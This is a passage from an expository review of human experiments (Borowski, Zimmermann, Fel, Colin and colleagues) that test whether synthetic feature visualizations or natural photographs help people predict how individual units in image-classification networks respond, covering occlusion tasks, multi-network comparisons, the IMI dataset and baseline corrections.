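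For one unit, nine people were right with synthetic images and only four with photographs, which suggests that resembling the query images is not always enough. Synthetic images also raised accuracy far above chance in the first experiment, so people can apply what they learn from them to real scenes. Most likely, both types of example convey something about the unit, and photographs also benefit from resembling the query images. The test cannot show how much of the difference of nine to nineteen points comes from this resemblance, because its two query images show different scenes.

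Borowski's doctoral thesis, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), covers this work and the experiment that followed it. The summary there is more cautious than the original paper's title. People can learn from synthetic images, but other images, such as photographs from the dataset, are also useful and "sometimes" more so. Borowski adds that a claim about a method must match the experiment behind it. These experiments support a claim about predicting responses to photographs.

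### Newer synthetic images

Both experiments used the method from *Feature Visualization*, and Borowski and colleagues left open whether other methods would do better. Newer synthetic images appear to help people more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO in which 174 participants judged which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would activate a unit more. They were right more often with MACO images than with the older kind.

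Görgün and colleagues asked 58 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well synthetic images for units inside a network matched image patches that strongly activated those units. Their own method, VITAL, received far more high ratings than MACO. This criterion favours VITAL, which works by imitating the activations of such patches. But VITAL also came first when participants chose between options. When people described in their own words what an image for an output class showed, their descriptions of VITAL's images were closest to the correct class.

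These studies compared synthetic images with one another. Neither gave a group of participants natural reference examples instead, so the results cannot show whether the newer methods help people as much as photographs do. In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein and Brendel looked for an upper bound on what people can learn from synthetic images. They had participants match five sets of photographs and concluded that the synthetic images did not sufficiently explain the hidden units.

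### The range between the extremes

Borowski and colleagues designed their experiments to find an upper bound on how helpful the examples are, so they chose query images from the extremes of each unit's activation range. They warn that the scores may not hold for less extreme images.

The experiments did not test whether people can predict how a unit responds to photographs between these extremes, which make up nearly all the photographs a network processes. For example, a unit might respond strongly to one pattern and moderately to another that never appears among its top photographs. Participants could score 100% without learning that the second pattern exists.

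Extreme query images also let participants choose correctly with only a rough idea of what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to the fur of long-haired dogs, but a participant has learned only that it responds more to animals than to buildings. If one query image shows a sheepdog and the other an office block, the participant will choose correctly and may well report high confidence. A choice between a sheepdog and a greyhound would test whether the participant had noticed the long fur, but such similar pairs hardly ever occur when one image comes from the top of the activation range and the other from the very bottom.

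## Do examples tell people which part of an image causes the response?

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the main argument for synthetic examples, which is that they show what makes a unit respond and leave out what merely accompanies it in photographs. The two query images in each pair were copies of one photograph with different parts covered, so participants could not choose correctly just by recognising the kind of scene, as they often can when the images show different scenes.

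Suppose a unit responds to a dog's eye and not to the face as a whole. If the argument in *Feature Visualization* is right, people who have studied synthetic examples for this unit should know how hiding the eye will affect its response, and people who have seen only photographs should be less sure.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in response to comments on the earlier two-choice experiments, including some from Chris Olah, the first author of *Feature Visualization*. They reasoned that someone who understands a cause can predict the effect of changing it. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already proposed a task in which a person says what would have to change in an input to change the model's output. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified it to a choice between two ready-made changes so they could run it with many people.

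### The occlusion task

Each trial starts from one of the 20 photographs that activate a unit of InceptionV1 most. A program covers part of the photograph with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels it hides. The square is 40% as wide as the picture and covers about 16% of its area. The program tries every position p, records the unit's activation a for the covered photograph x_p, and keeps two copies:

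correct query image: the p with the highest a(x_p)

wrong query image: the p with the lowest a(x_p)

In the wrong copy, the square hides the part of the image that most affects the unit's response, while in the correct copy it hides a part that has little effect.

The participant sees nine maximally activating reference examples on the left of the screen, with no minimally activating ones, and the intact photograph above its two covered copies on the right. The task is to pick the copy that activates the unit more. To do this reliably, participants have to work out what the reference examples have in common, find it in the photograph, and choose the copy that shows more of it. The instructions explained this with a photograph of a bird and a dog in water. The reference examples contained bird-like shapes, so the right answer was the copy in which the square covered the dog.

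A grey-brown square in the middle of a photograph is unusual for a network trained on ordinary pictures, so it might disturb the activations in ways unrelated to the part it hides. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely categories for each photograph before and after adding the square. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the images. This makes a severe disturbance unlikely, although they checked only the network's final output, not the tested units.

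The experiment covered 18 units, two from each of the nine Inception modules. One came from the branch with 3 by 3 templates and the other from the pooling branch. Five groups of 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged all 18 units once, with a different type of reference example for each group:

- The synthetic group saw nine optimised images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.
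- The natural group saw nine strongly activating photographs.
- The mixed group saw five photographs and four synthetic images.
- The blurred group saw the same photographs as the natural group, but with everything blurred except one square. The program placed this square where it preserved the most activation.
- The last group saw no examples.

Each group had ten sets of query images, and five workers judged each set. Before the main trials, everyone who saw examples had to get all four trials in a practice block right within five attempts. Only the practice trials gave feedback.

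### Small gains from every type of example

The two first authors also completed every trial in all five conditions. The scores, with margins of two standard errors, were as follows:

| Reference examples | Crowd workers | The two authors | Workers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% (±4) | 69% (±5) | 7.1 seconds |
| Natural | 67% (±3) | 73% (±3) | 6.1 seconds |
| Mixed | 67% (±3) | 68% (±4) | 7.8 seconds |
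| Blurred | 66% (±3) | 70% (±4) | 9.0 seconds |
| None | 60% (±3) | 62% (±3) | 3.9 seconds |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic examples, but its results section and the project page both give 67%.

Every type of example improved the workers' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and no type was significantly better than another. Synthetic examples raised accuracy by seven points, compared with about 30 in the first laboratory experiment of Borowski and colleagues. So people learned a little from synthetic examples about which part of a photograph matters, but no more than they learned from photographs. The margins of error allow a difference of a few points between the types, but not the large advantage one would expect if synthetic images isolated causes and people could see this.

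Carelessness probably doesn't explain the workers' low scores. The authors, who knew the task best, scored only one to six points higher. The workers also took about two to five seconds longer per trial when they had examples, so they evidently looked at the examples.

Workers who saw the blurred photographs did no better than those who saw the intact ones, and took longest, even though the blurring largely reveals which part of each reference photograph the unit responds to. Perhaps people could not recognise the isolated fragments without their surroundings. It is also possible that the hard part was finding the feature's counterpart in a new photograph, not locating the feature in the reference examples. Combining photographs with synthetic images did not help either, although researchers commonly look at both together.

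Photographs had no advantage over synthetic images for online workers in the occlusion task. Both groups scored 67%, whereas workers choosing between two different scenes in the earlier task had scored 84% with natural examples and 65% with synthetic ones. This fits the suspicion that photographs had helped partly because they resemble one of the query images as a whole, a shortcut that Colin and colleagues call semantic grouping. The occlusion task removes this shortcut because its two query images are copies of the same photograph. But the comparison is loose, since all the occlusion scores lie close together and leave little room for a gap. The authors themselves also still did somewhat better with photographs.

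### Rules that use no examples

The workers without examples were right in 60% of trials, ten points above chance. They must have had some idea of which parts of a photograph tend to matter. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well several simple rules would do on the same trials:

| Rule for choosing a copy | Proportion correct |
|---|---|
| Keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Cover the area with less variation between pixels | 63% |
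| Cover the area that people are less likely to look at | 61% |
| Keep the centre of the picture visible | 49% |

The third rule used DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a picture. For the rule about the main object, three authors judged which copy hid more of the most prominent object. In 58 of the 180 trials, they saw no clear main object or disagreed, so the calculation treated the choice as a guess.

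The best rules are thus within four percentage points of the accuracy of people who studied nine reference examples. In the appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues also score the rule about the main object by the majority vote of the three authors, instead of averaging their separate scores. Scored this way, the rule reaches 70%, more than any group of workers. If it was right in about half of the 58 unclear trials, it was right in roughly 80% of the other 122.

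ImageNet training rewards a network for recognising objects, so many of its units respond to parts of objects, and a square covering the sky or the lawn seldom affects them. A participant who always assumes that the main object matters most will therefore do well without having learned anything about the particular unit. Comparing participants who saw examples with those who saw none is still the fair way to measure what examples add, because people without examples did not follow the best rule consistently. But the rules show that a participant can score 67% with little knowledge of the unit.

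### Agreement between participants

Two groups can have the same accuracy and still make different choices. To compare choices trial by trial, Zimmermann and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two people for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two people always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts. If both choose each side half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.40 means they make the same choice in 70% of trials.

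Agreement between groups did not exceed 0.40 for any pair. Within groups, agreement was 0.33 among workers with natural examples, 0.28 among those without examples, and 0.14 among those with synthetic examples. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more familiar with photographs and therefore draw more consistent information from them.

Agreement between workers who saw synthetic examples is low even for people who are right 67% of the time. Two such people answering independently would agree in 0.67² + 0.33², or about 56%, of trials, which gives a kappa of 0.12. So these workers shared hardly any tendencies beyond being right more often than not, and they seem to have interpreted the same images differently. A precise picture of a cause should have led them to the same answer.

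The highest agreement, 0.40, was between workers who saw natural examples and the rule based on where people look. Workers who saw no examples agreed with that rule at 0.32. Natural examples therefore did not draw people away from the most eye-catching part of the photograph, and may have made them more likely to choose it.

### Easy and hard units

Accuracy varied much more between units than between types of example, and the five groups usually had similar scores on the same unit. For most units, accuracy was close to chance or somewhat above it. A few units were easy, such as a pooling unit in the eighth module that seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black, which was clearly visible in both the reference examples and the query images. For a pooling unit in the second module, people did clearly worse than chance, so what they inferred from the images misled them.

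Some of this variation comes from the trials themselves. All the query photographs activated their units strongly, but the square did not always make much difference. The relevant measure is the relative activation difference:

(activation of the correct copy − activation of the wrong copy) / activation of the intact photograph

People tended to be more accurate when the difference was larger. For pooling units, the rank correlation between the difference and accuracy was 0.49 across all types of example. For units with 3 by 3 templates, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.16 with natural examples and 0.05 with synthetic ones.

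The correlation for pooling units was nearly as strong among workers who had seen no examples (0.43). These workers did not know what the feature was, so the correlation cannot be explained by the feature being easier to detect. More likely, the square makes a large difference when it hides something conspicuous, and people guess that conspicuous things matter.

### Is a square patch too blunt?

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a patch of fixed size and shape limits how precisely it can cover the part of an image that drives a unit. This matters for the claim they set out to test, because in a photograph of a whole dog, a square of 90 pixels may hide both the eye and most of the face. A participant who believes the unit responds to faces will then correctly choose the same copy as one who knows it responds to eyes.

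The position of the other square adds to the problem. The program places it where it reduces the response least, which is often on the background. People then choose between an important region and an unimportant one, which they can do without distinguishing the cause of the response from something that usually appears with it. A direct test of the example would cover only the eye in one copy and the rest of the face in the other.

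So the experiment could have missed an advantage of synthetic examples for making fine distinctions. But the coarse patch does not explain why scores were so low. The task required only the rough location of a feature, which should be easy for someone who understands the unit even approximately, yet people with examples were wrong in a third of the trials.

Part of the reason may be that some features, such as the texture of grass or fur, can activate a unit all over the photograph. Because the experiment averages a channel's activation over the whole image, hiding one sixth of the texture lowers the average only a little, wherever the square is. The two squares can also overlap. Such trials have a correct answer by definition, but the difference in activation may be too small for anyone to see. Patches shaped to fit each feature would help separate these cases from real failures of understanding,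 and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest more complex interventions for later studies.

The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that people who look at these synthetic images are better at identifying which region of a photograph matters than people who look at photographs. It is weaker evidence about whether the synthetic images contain more precise information that a more sensitive test could reveal.

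### The test of MACO

The synthetic images in the 2021 experiment came from a method developed on one older network. In 2023, Fel and colleagues adapted the occlusion task to test whether MACO produces more helpful images. MACO fixes the strength of coarse and fine detail at the average for photographs.

The researchers recruited 191 people on Prolific, a website for research participants, and excluded 17 who had performed significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each participant was in one of four groups. One group saw no images, and another saw images made with the older method. The other two saw MACO images, one with the unimportant areas made transparent and one without this mask.

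The units came from the output layers of two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer. Each unit stood for one of 19 categories, including peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot. Every participant judged all 19 categories for all three networks in 57 trials, each with a different photograph. The reference display was a grid of four synthetic images.

Fel and colleagues first placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had done, in a pilot study with 42 people. Even those who saw no examples were right in 83% of trials, because the harmless square often landed on the background. In the main experiment, they therefore put that square on an object of another category or on a different part of the same object. The pilot confirms that the original placement can make the answer obvious, at least for units that represent whole objects. With units inside InceptionV1, people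 without examples had been right in only 60% of trials.

The analysis compared the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of correct answers for every wrong one. Fel and colleagues report the differences on a logarithmic scale. Converted back into odds, they are:

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against no examples | 0.92 | 2.5 times as high |
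| MACO with mask, against no examples | 0.69 | 2.0 times as high |
| MACO without mask, against the older method | 0.66 | 1.9 times as high |
| MACO with mask, against the older method | 0.43 | 1.5 times as high |

All four differences were statistically significant. The results imply that a person who would be right in 60% of trials without examples would be right in about 79% with unmasked MACO images, 75% with masked ones and 66% with the older images, though the improvement with the older images was not significant. Masking also made no significant difference.

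Trials were harder for the vision transformer than for the two convolutional networks. The analysis assumed that each type of image helped equally for all three networks, because a model without this assumption fitted about equally well. The analysis therefore shows that the transformer's trials were harder overall, including for people who saw no images, but not that MACO works less well on transformers.

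Better synthesis did change part of the 2021 result. MACO images clearly helped people, whereas the older synthetic images had helped them only slightly, if at all. Fel and colleagues did not include a group that saw photographs, so it remains open whether synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs do. They attribute the earlier advantage of photographs partly to the unrealistic look of synthetic images, but their experiment was not designed to test this.

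The choice of output units also makes the benefit harder to interpret. Someone who recognises broccoli in the synthetic images can keep the broccoli visible, and the word "broccoli" might have helped as much. MACO images are easier to recognise, at least for other networks. Six networks that were not used to make the images assigned 82% to 97% of those made from a ResNet to the intended category, compared with 20% to 64% of the older kind. Recognising a category is useful, but much easier than learning that a unit responds to the eye and not to the face around it. Some trials came closer to testing that distinction by contrasting two parts of one object, but Fel and colleagues do not report them separately.

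*Sparks of Explainability* defends the move away from units inside the network and cautions that testing "on a neuron-by-neuron basis" may not be advisable. If a polysemantic unit responds to both cats and cars, a participant who has seen mainly cats cannot know which part of a car causes the response. Output units largely avoid this problem because training ties each one to a single category, but this also makes it easy for participants to predict their responses without understanding how the network produces them.

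## Do the results hold for other networks and for less extreme images?

The two-choice experiments described so far used only InceptionV1 and took their query images from the extremes of each unit's activation range. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with nine networks, and for two of them also tried query images with less extreme activations. People did about equally well on all nine networks, but much worse with the less extreme images.

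### Nine networks

The researchers wanted to know whether larger networks and training datasets had made single units easier to understand. There were two reasons to expect this. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features that people would also use. Larger networks also have more units, so they may have less need to pack several features into one unit, as the superposition hypothesis describes.

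The smallest network was InceptionV1, which the study calls GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (adjustable weights). The largest was ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. The networks between them in size were ResNet-50, the wider WideResNet-50, the deeper DenseNet-201 and ViT-B, a vision transformer. The study also included an adversarially robust version of ResNet-50, which small, deliberate changes to an image are less likely to mislead.

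The last two networks had the same architectures as ResNet-50 and ViT-B but were trained with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions. They learned from 400 million images, while the ordinary versions learned from about one million ImageNet photographs. Comparing these pairs is the study's most direct test of dataset size, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size because CLIP also changes what the network learns to do.

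### Choosing units and participants

For each network, the researchers first picked a layer at random and then a unit within it. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so drawing from all units at once would have selected mostly units from those layers. A network's score is therefore closer to an average over its layers than to an average over its units.

To decide how many units they needed, they ran a pilot in which members of their laboratory judged units from GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The two networks' scores differed by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives an effect size of

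d = 0.10 / 0.15 ≈ 0.67

They regarded a difference of 10 points as large enough to matter in practice, and calculated that detecting it reliably would take 86 units per network. They also wanted 30 answers per unit. If people choose correctly with probability p, the standard error of a unit's score is

√( p(1 − p) / 30 )

which is at most about 9 percentage points. With 40 trials per participant, 86 units did not give a whole number of participants, so they settled for 84:

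84 × 30 / 40 = 63 participants

for each network and type of example. Over the whole study, they tested 767 units.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw nine maximally and nine minimally activating examples in each trial, as in the original experiment. Each unit had ten sets of images, and three workers judged each set. The on-screen question was which of the two central images better matched the references on the right. It was only about resemblance and did not mention a network.

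More than 1,900 people gave 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The researchers excluded workers who failed more than one of five catch trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. Of the excluded responses, 10,570 failed only because the worker had taken part before.

### No benefit from scale

With natural examples, people were right in about 80% of trials for every network. They scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B, but Colin and colleagues later found that this order reversed when they corrected for shortcuts in the task. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the other eight networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and people did worse on ConvNeXt and ViT-B.

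Better classifiers were not easier to interpret either. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but their interpretability scores with natural examples varied much less and showed no relation to accuracy. With synthetic examples, scores fell as accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked the networks by how closely their decisions resembled people's.

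The study was designed to detect differences of 10 points, so it is good evidence that larger networks and datasets had not made units much easier to interpret, though it could have missed smaller differences. The abstract goes further and suggests that modern networks sacrifice interpretability for accuracy. The evidence for that is weak, because the nine networks differ in several ways at once and the scores with natural examples show no such trend.

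A larger comparison does point to a modest decline. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) used software that imitates people's choices in the two-choice task to score more than 70 million units from 835 networks. GoogLeNet again scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the variation came from the hardest units in each network. The easiest units scored about 0.95 in almost every network.

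The 2024 results partly support the idea that more units help. Wider layers tended to have higher scores, as one would expect if their features had less need to share units. But width often varies with other properties, such as depth, so this is weak evidence.

### Natural examples ahead in every comparison

People did better with natural examples than with synthetic ones for all seven convolutional networks, the only networks for which the study had both. The advantage of natural examples is therefore not limited to GoogLeNet, although these photographs resemble the query images, which may have helped in all seven comparisons.

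People scored substantially higher with synthetic examples for the adversarially robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, and higher than for every other network except GoogLeNet. A robust network responds less to the fine, noisy patterns that optimisation tends to produce, so its synthetic images have to contain more visible structure. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic examples, even for the robust network.

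This result suggests that scores with synthetic examples fell as accuracy rose because the method makes worse images for newer networks. If the units themselves had become harder to understand, scores with natural examples should have fallen as well. The researchers adjusted two of the settings for making the images for each network, but most of the settings still came from work on GoogLeNet. Fel and colleagues also found too much fine detail in images made for a transformer, which fits this explanation.

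Participants were also worse at judging whether their answers were right when the examples were synthetic. With photographs, for almost every network, they were right more often when they reported high confidence than low confidence. With synthetic examples, this held for two networks at most.

### Differences within a network

Scores varied far more between units of the same network than between networks, so the researchers checked whether the easy units followed a pattern. The first column below gives the correlation between a layer's position in the network and its average score for natural examples, where a positive number means that later layers were easier. The second gives the correlation between each unit's scores for natural and synthetic examples.

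| Network | Layer position and score | Natural and synthetic scores |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | 0.37* |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 0.27* |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39* | 0.11 |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 | 0.46* |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 | 0.31* |
| ViT-B | 0.26 | not tested |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.64* | not tested |

\* statistically significant (p < 0.05)

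Later layers were significantly easier only in the two CLIP networks. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret at the expense of early ones. The training goal is an equally plausible cause. Captions describe whole objects and scenes, so a network trained to match images to captions may develop units for things people have words for.

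Depth may still matter in the other seven networks, even though they showed no significant effect. With 84 units spread over many layers, each layer has only a few, so its average is imprecise. In the 2024 comparison of 835 networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found that scores fell over the first fifth of a network, rose steadily through most of the rest and dropped again in the last tenth. A pattern like this would be hard to see with only nine networks and a few units per layer.

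The second column shows that units people understand from photographs are not always understandable from synthetic images. The highest correlation is 0.46, and for three networks the correlation is not significant. Random error in the scores weakens these correlations somewhat. They still suggest that interpretability depends partly on the examples, so a score of 90% with photographs does not show that a unit is easy to interpret by other means.

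### Less extreme query images

To make the task harder, the researchers took the strongly activating query images from further down the ranking of training photographs, and moved the weakly activating ones in from the other end. The reference examples remained extreme. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so the settings correspond to roughly these ranks:

| Setting | Percentile of the strongly activating query image | Approximate rank |
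|---|---|---|
| Easy | just below the reference examples | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th | 192,000 |

The researchers tested ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. With natural examples, accuracy dropped sharply from the easy to the medium setting and fell further as the query images became less extreme. They tested synthetic examples in a harder setting only for ResNet-50, and accuracy there fell almost to chance. The paper's text attributes this fall to the small step from easy to medium, but the plot labels the setting "hard".

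Zimmermann and colleagues describe the medium setting as only slightly more difficult. This is right in the sense that an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but it ranks about 12,600 places below the easy query images. Many units respond strongly to things that appear in far fewer than 12,600 photographs, so someone who has seen nine photographs from the top 180 may never have seen anything like the image at rank 12,800.

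The result confirms Borowski and colleagues' warning that scores from extreme query images may not hold for less extreme ones. A score of 80% shows only that people can recognise other images among those a unit responds to most.

Units that were easy in the first setting did not necessarily stay easy. Nearly all became harder, but the size of the drop was not strongly related to the original score. Some of this variation is chance. With 30 answers, the measured score of a unit whose true score is 80% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points. Still, a researcher who uses extreme query images to select the most interpretable units cannot assume that people understand those units over the rest of their range.

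The researchers meant to use the same 80 units at every level of difficulty, but because of a design mistake only 63 were the same. Accuracy fell just as rapidly when they analysed those 63 alone.

### Could the harder images show a different behaviour?

The harder task might be unfair if a unit responds to different things at its highest and moderate activations. For example, if a unit responds very strongly to bicycle wheels and moderately to striped shirts, participants whose reference examples show only wheels would fail in the medium setting even if they understood those examples perfectly.

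Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the images that activate a unit most strongly form a separate group, which should appear as a small second peak at the high end of the unit's activation distribution. They plotted the distributions for 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units, and each had one peak, with activations thinning out smoothly towards the extremes. They concluded that the easy and harder query images belong to the same range of behaviour.

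This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because GoogLeNet was not one of the two networks in the difficulty test. A single peak can also contain two kinds of response. When two equally large groups of images have bell-shaped activations with the same standard deviation σ, the combined distribution has only one peak as long as

distance between the two averages ≤ 2σ

A unit that responds to both cats and cars could easily satisfy this condition. A rare feature is harder still to detect. If wheels appear in one in a thousand of the 1.28 million training photographs, about 1,280 contain them. That is enough to fill all the reference examples and the easy query images, but too few to produce a visible peak in the full set. The images around rank 12,800 could contain no wheels.

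The participants may have misunderstood the examples, or the examples may have lacked the information participants needed. Better pictures of the strongest responses might correct a misunderstanding. But if the unit behaves differently at moderate activations, people would need to see examples from that range, which the experiment did not include. Either way, the usual set of extreme examples is a poor guide to most of what a unit does.

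### The dataset as a benchmark

The researchers released their data in July 2023 as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), or IMI. It was the first dataset of human interpretability measurements to cover several networks and more than one type of example. Each response records which query image the person chose, how confident they were and how long they took. The dataset also includes the query images and reference examples, so others can reconstruct what participants saw. Responses that failed the quality checks are in a separate file. The first public version has more than 120,000 responses, including more than 69,000 that passed, which is somewhat fewer than the paper reports.

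IMI is mainly meant to help researchers develop automatic measures of interpretability, which have to predict people's scores from the images or from the unit's activations. IMI does not prescribe which properties of a unit to use or how to split units into training and test sets. The right split depends on the measure's purpose. A measure meant for new networks should be tested on networks it was not fitted to, while a measure meant for one network can be tested on held-out units from that network.

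Zimmermann and colleagues tried two simple predictors. They expected units to be easier when their activation was concentrated in one part of the image, because people might then find the feature more quickly. In the convolutional networks, concentration was a poor predictor, with correlations from −0.24 to 0.14. They also expected units that respond to few images to be easier, since such units may detect something specific. The share of images on which a unit was inactive had a correlation of 0.40 with its score in the CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.34 in DenseNet-201, but the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative in several other networks. The researchers found no strong relationship overall.

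Extending IMI with more human answers is expensive. The study cost about $12,000 in worker payments and platform fees, including payments for responses that failed the checks. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Making new synthetic examples also takes a lot of computing. For most of the networks, making them for 100 units took 25 graphics processors about 12 hours, whereas finding natural examples requires only one pass of the training photographs through the network.

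IMI has only about 30 answers per unit, which also limits how well it can distinguish between good automatic measures. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in their 2024 paper that random error in these answers would limit even an excellent measure to a correlation of about 0.82 with the human scores of single units. Once a measure comes close to that figure, showing that another is better requires more human data. Averages over whole networks are more reliable, but there are only nine networks to compare.

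Collecting more answers of the same kind would leave some questions open. The study had no trials without reference examples, so we can tell from IMI how far people's scores lie above 50%, but not how much the examples improved their predictions. IMI also covers only single units, not directions in a layer's activations. The researchers argue that people's success shows that studying single units is not entirely misguided, but they accept that it does not rule out other ways of encoding features. IMI also records what people chose but not why, so we cannot tell whether a participant recognised the feathers or merely matched birds.

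## What does a score in these tests measure?

Participants in the two-choice task can pick the right image without recognising anything in the maximally activating examples. If one of the query images obviously belongs with the minimally activating examples, they only have to choose the other one.

### Choosing by elimination

Colin and colleagues illustrate this with a trial in the format of the 2023 study. The minimally activating examples show that the unit does not detect corn, so a participant can rule out the query image that goes with them. The participant doesn't need to know what the maximally activating examples have in common, which is hard to say.

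This strategy works because the wrong query image and the minimally activating examples always come from the bottom of the activation range. Some participants in the first laboratory experiment had already described it in interviews.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, an earlier paper by the same group (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), calls the problem a "semantic confound". It treats the proportion correct as a measure of visual coherence, meaning how reliably people can recognise a common pattern in the maximally activating images and find it in new ones. Elimination weakens the link between score and coherence, because a unit whose maximally activating images have no common pattern can still get a high score if its minimally activating images are all alike.

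### A control with uninformative examples

To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment in 2026 with units from ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the minimally activating examples but replaced the maximally activating ones with photographs from around rank 25,000 of 50,000, which show little about what a unit responds to. If the task measured only what people learn from the maximally activating examples, participants should have scored about 50%.

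For ResNet-50, 62 participants answered correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants answered correctly in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Both scores are significantly above chance, but they differ by more than six percentage points, so the baseline for a score depends on the network.

Still, the effect is modest. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B, which is 33 and 30 points above chance. The control reproduces only 10 of those points for ResNet-50 and 4 for ViT-B.

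Elimination may not explain all of these points. The middling photographs activate the unit more than the minimally activating ones, so they may slightly resemble the correct query image. But the control could also underestimate how much elimination helps in the original task. When people see smooth surfaces on one side and shaggy animals on the other, they can tell that texture is what matters. With a jumble in place of the animals, they may not notice what the smooth surfaces have in common.

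### The ranking depends on the correction

Colin and colleagues subtract each baseline from the original score:

ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points

ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points (the paper gives 27)

This reverses the ranking, with the transformer now ahead. But a network with a high baseline has less room for improvement. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. Dividing by this headroom gives

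ResNet-50: (83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) = 0.575

ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 0.569

which is nearly a tie. The original scores are rounded to whole percentages, and a rounding error of half a point would change either result by about 0.01, more than the difference between them.

A simple model shows what each correction measures. Suppose participants would get a share *b* of trials right even with uninformative examples. In the remaining trials, they are right only if they understand the maximally activating examples, which happens with probability *u*. The score is then

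p = b + (1 − b)u

Subtraction gives (1 − b)u, the share of all trials that people answered correctly only because they had the maximally activating examples. Dividing this by 1 − b gives *u*, which is closer to what a comparison of networks is meant to measure. However, the result is correct only if people understand the examples equally often whether or not they could have answered without them. They may not, because units with a clear pattern at one end of their range may tend to have one at the other end too.

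A third option is to compare the odds of a correct answer with the odds at baseline, as in the analysis of the MACO images.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Points above baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 | ViT-B/32 |
| Share of the headroom | 0.575 | 0.569 | nearly equal |
| Odds relative to baseline | 3.3 times | 3.5 times | ViT-B/32, slightly |

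The control is good evidence that raw scores from different networks are not on a common scale, but weak evidence that the transformer's units are easier to understand.

### Are minimally activating examples a fair clue?

One could argue that the scores need no correction, because the task tests whether people can predict a unit's activation, and what lowers the activation is part of the unit's behaviour. Borowski and colleagues found that minimally activating examples improve predictions, and they cite earlier evidence that negative examples help people understand a set of data. On this view, ResNet-50's higher score is justified because people can more easily recognise both ends of its units' activation ranges.

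This reply has two problems. The first is that many networks apply ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero before they reach the next layer. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before this step, so participants may learn to distinguish strongly negative values from slightly negative ones, a difference that later layers never receive.

Second, one of the two query images always comes from the very bottom of the range, so the task makes this knowledge look more useful than it is for ordinary photographs.

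Minimally activating examples are legitimate evidence for the claim that people can tell the two ends of a unit's range apart, but they inflate the score if the claim is that people know what the feature is.

### Control trials and trials without examples

Trials without examples provide a different baseline, because they measure how well people do on hunches alone. In the occlusion task, workers without examples happened to score 60%, the same as the ResNet-50 control, but they had no minimally activating examples to help them eliminate an answer.

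Subtracting the score without examples shows what the whole display is worth. Subtracting the control score shows what the maximally activating examples add for someone who already has the minimally activating ones. The second figure will be smaller if both groups reveal the same contrast, since either would then have been enough. Separating the two contributions takes four displays:

| | With minimally activating examples | Without them |
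|---|---|---|
| **With maximally activating examples** | the usual task | maximally activating examples only |
| **Without informative maximally activating examples** | the control | no examples |

Borowski and colleagues tested three of these displays on InceptionV1 across two experiments, but they did not test the control. Colin and colleagues ran the control on two other networks. An experiment that tested all four displays on the same units would show how much the two clues overlap.

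### Precision for a single unit

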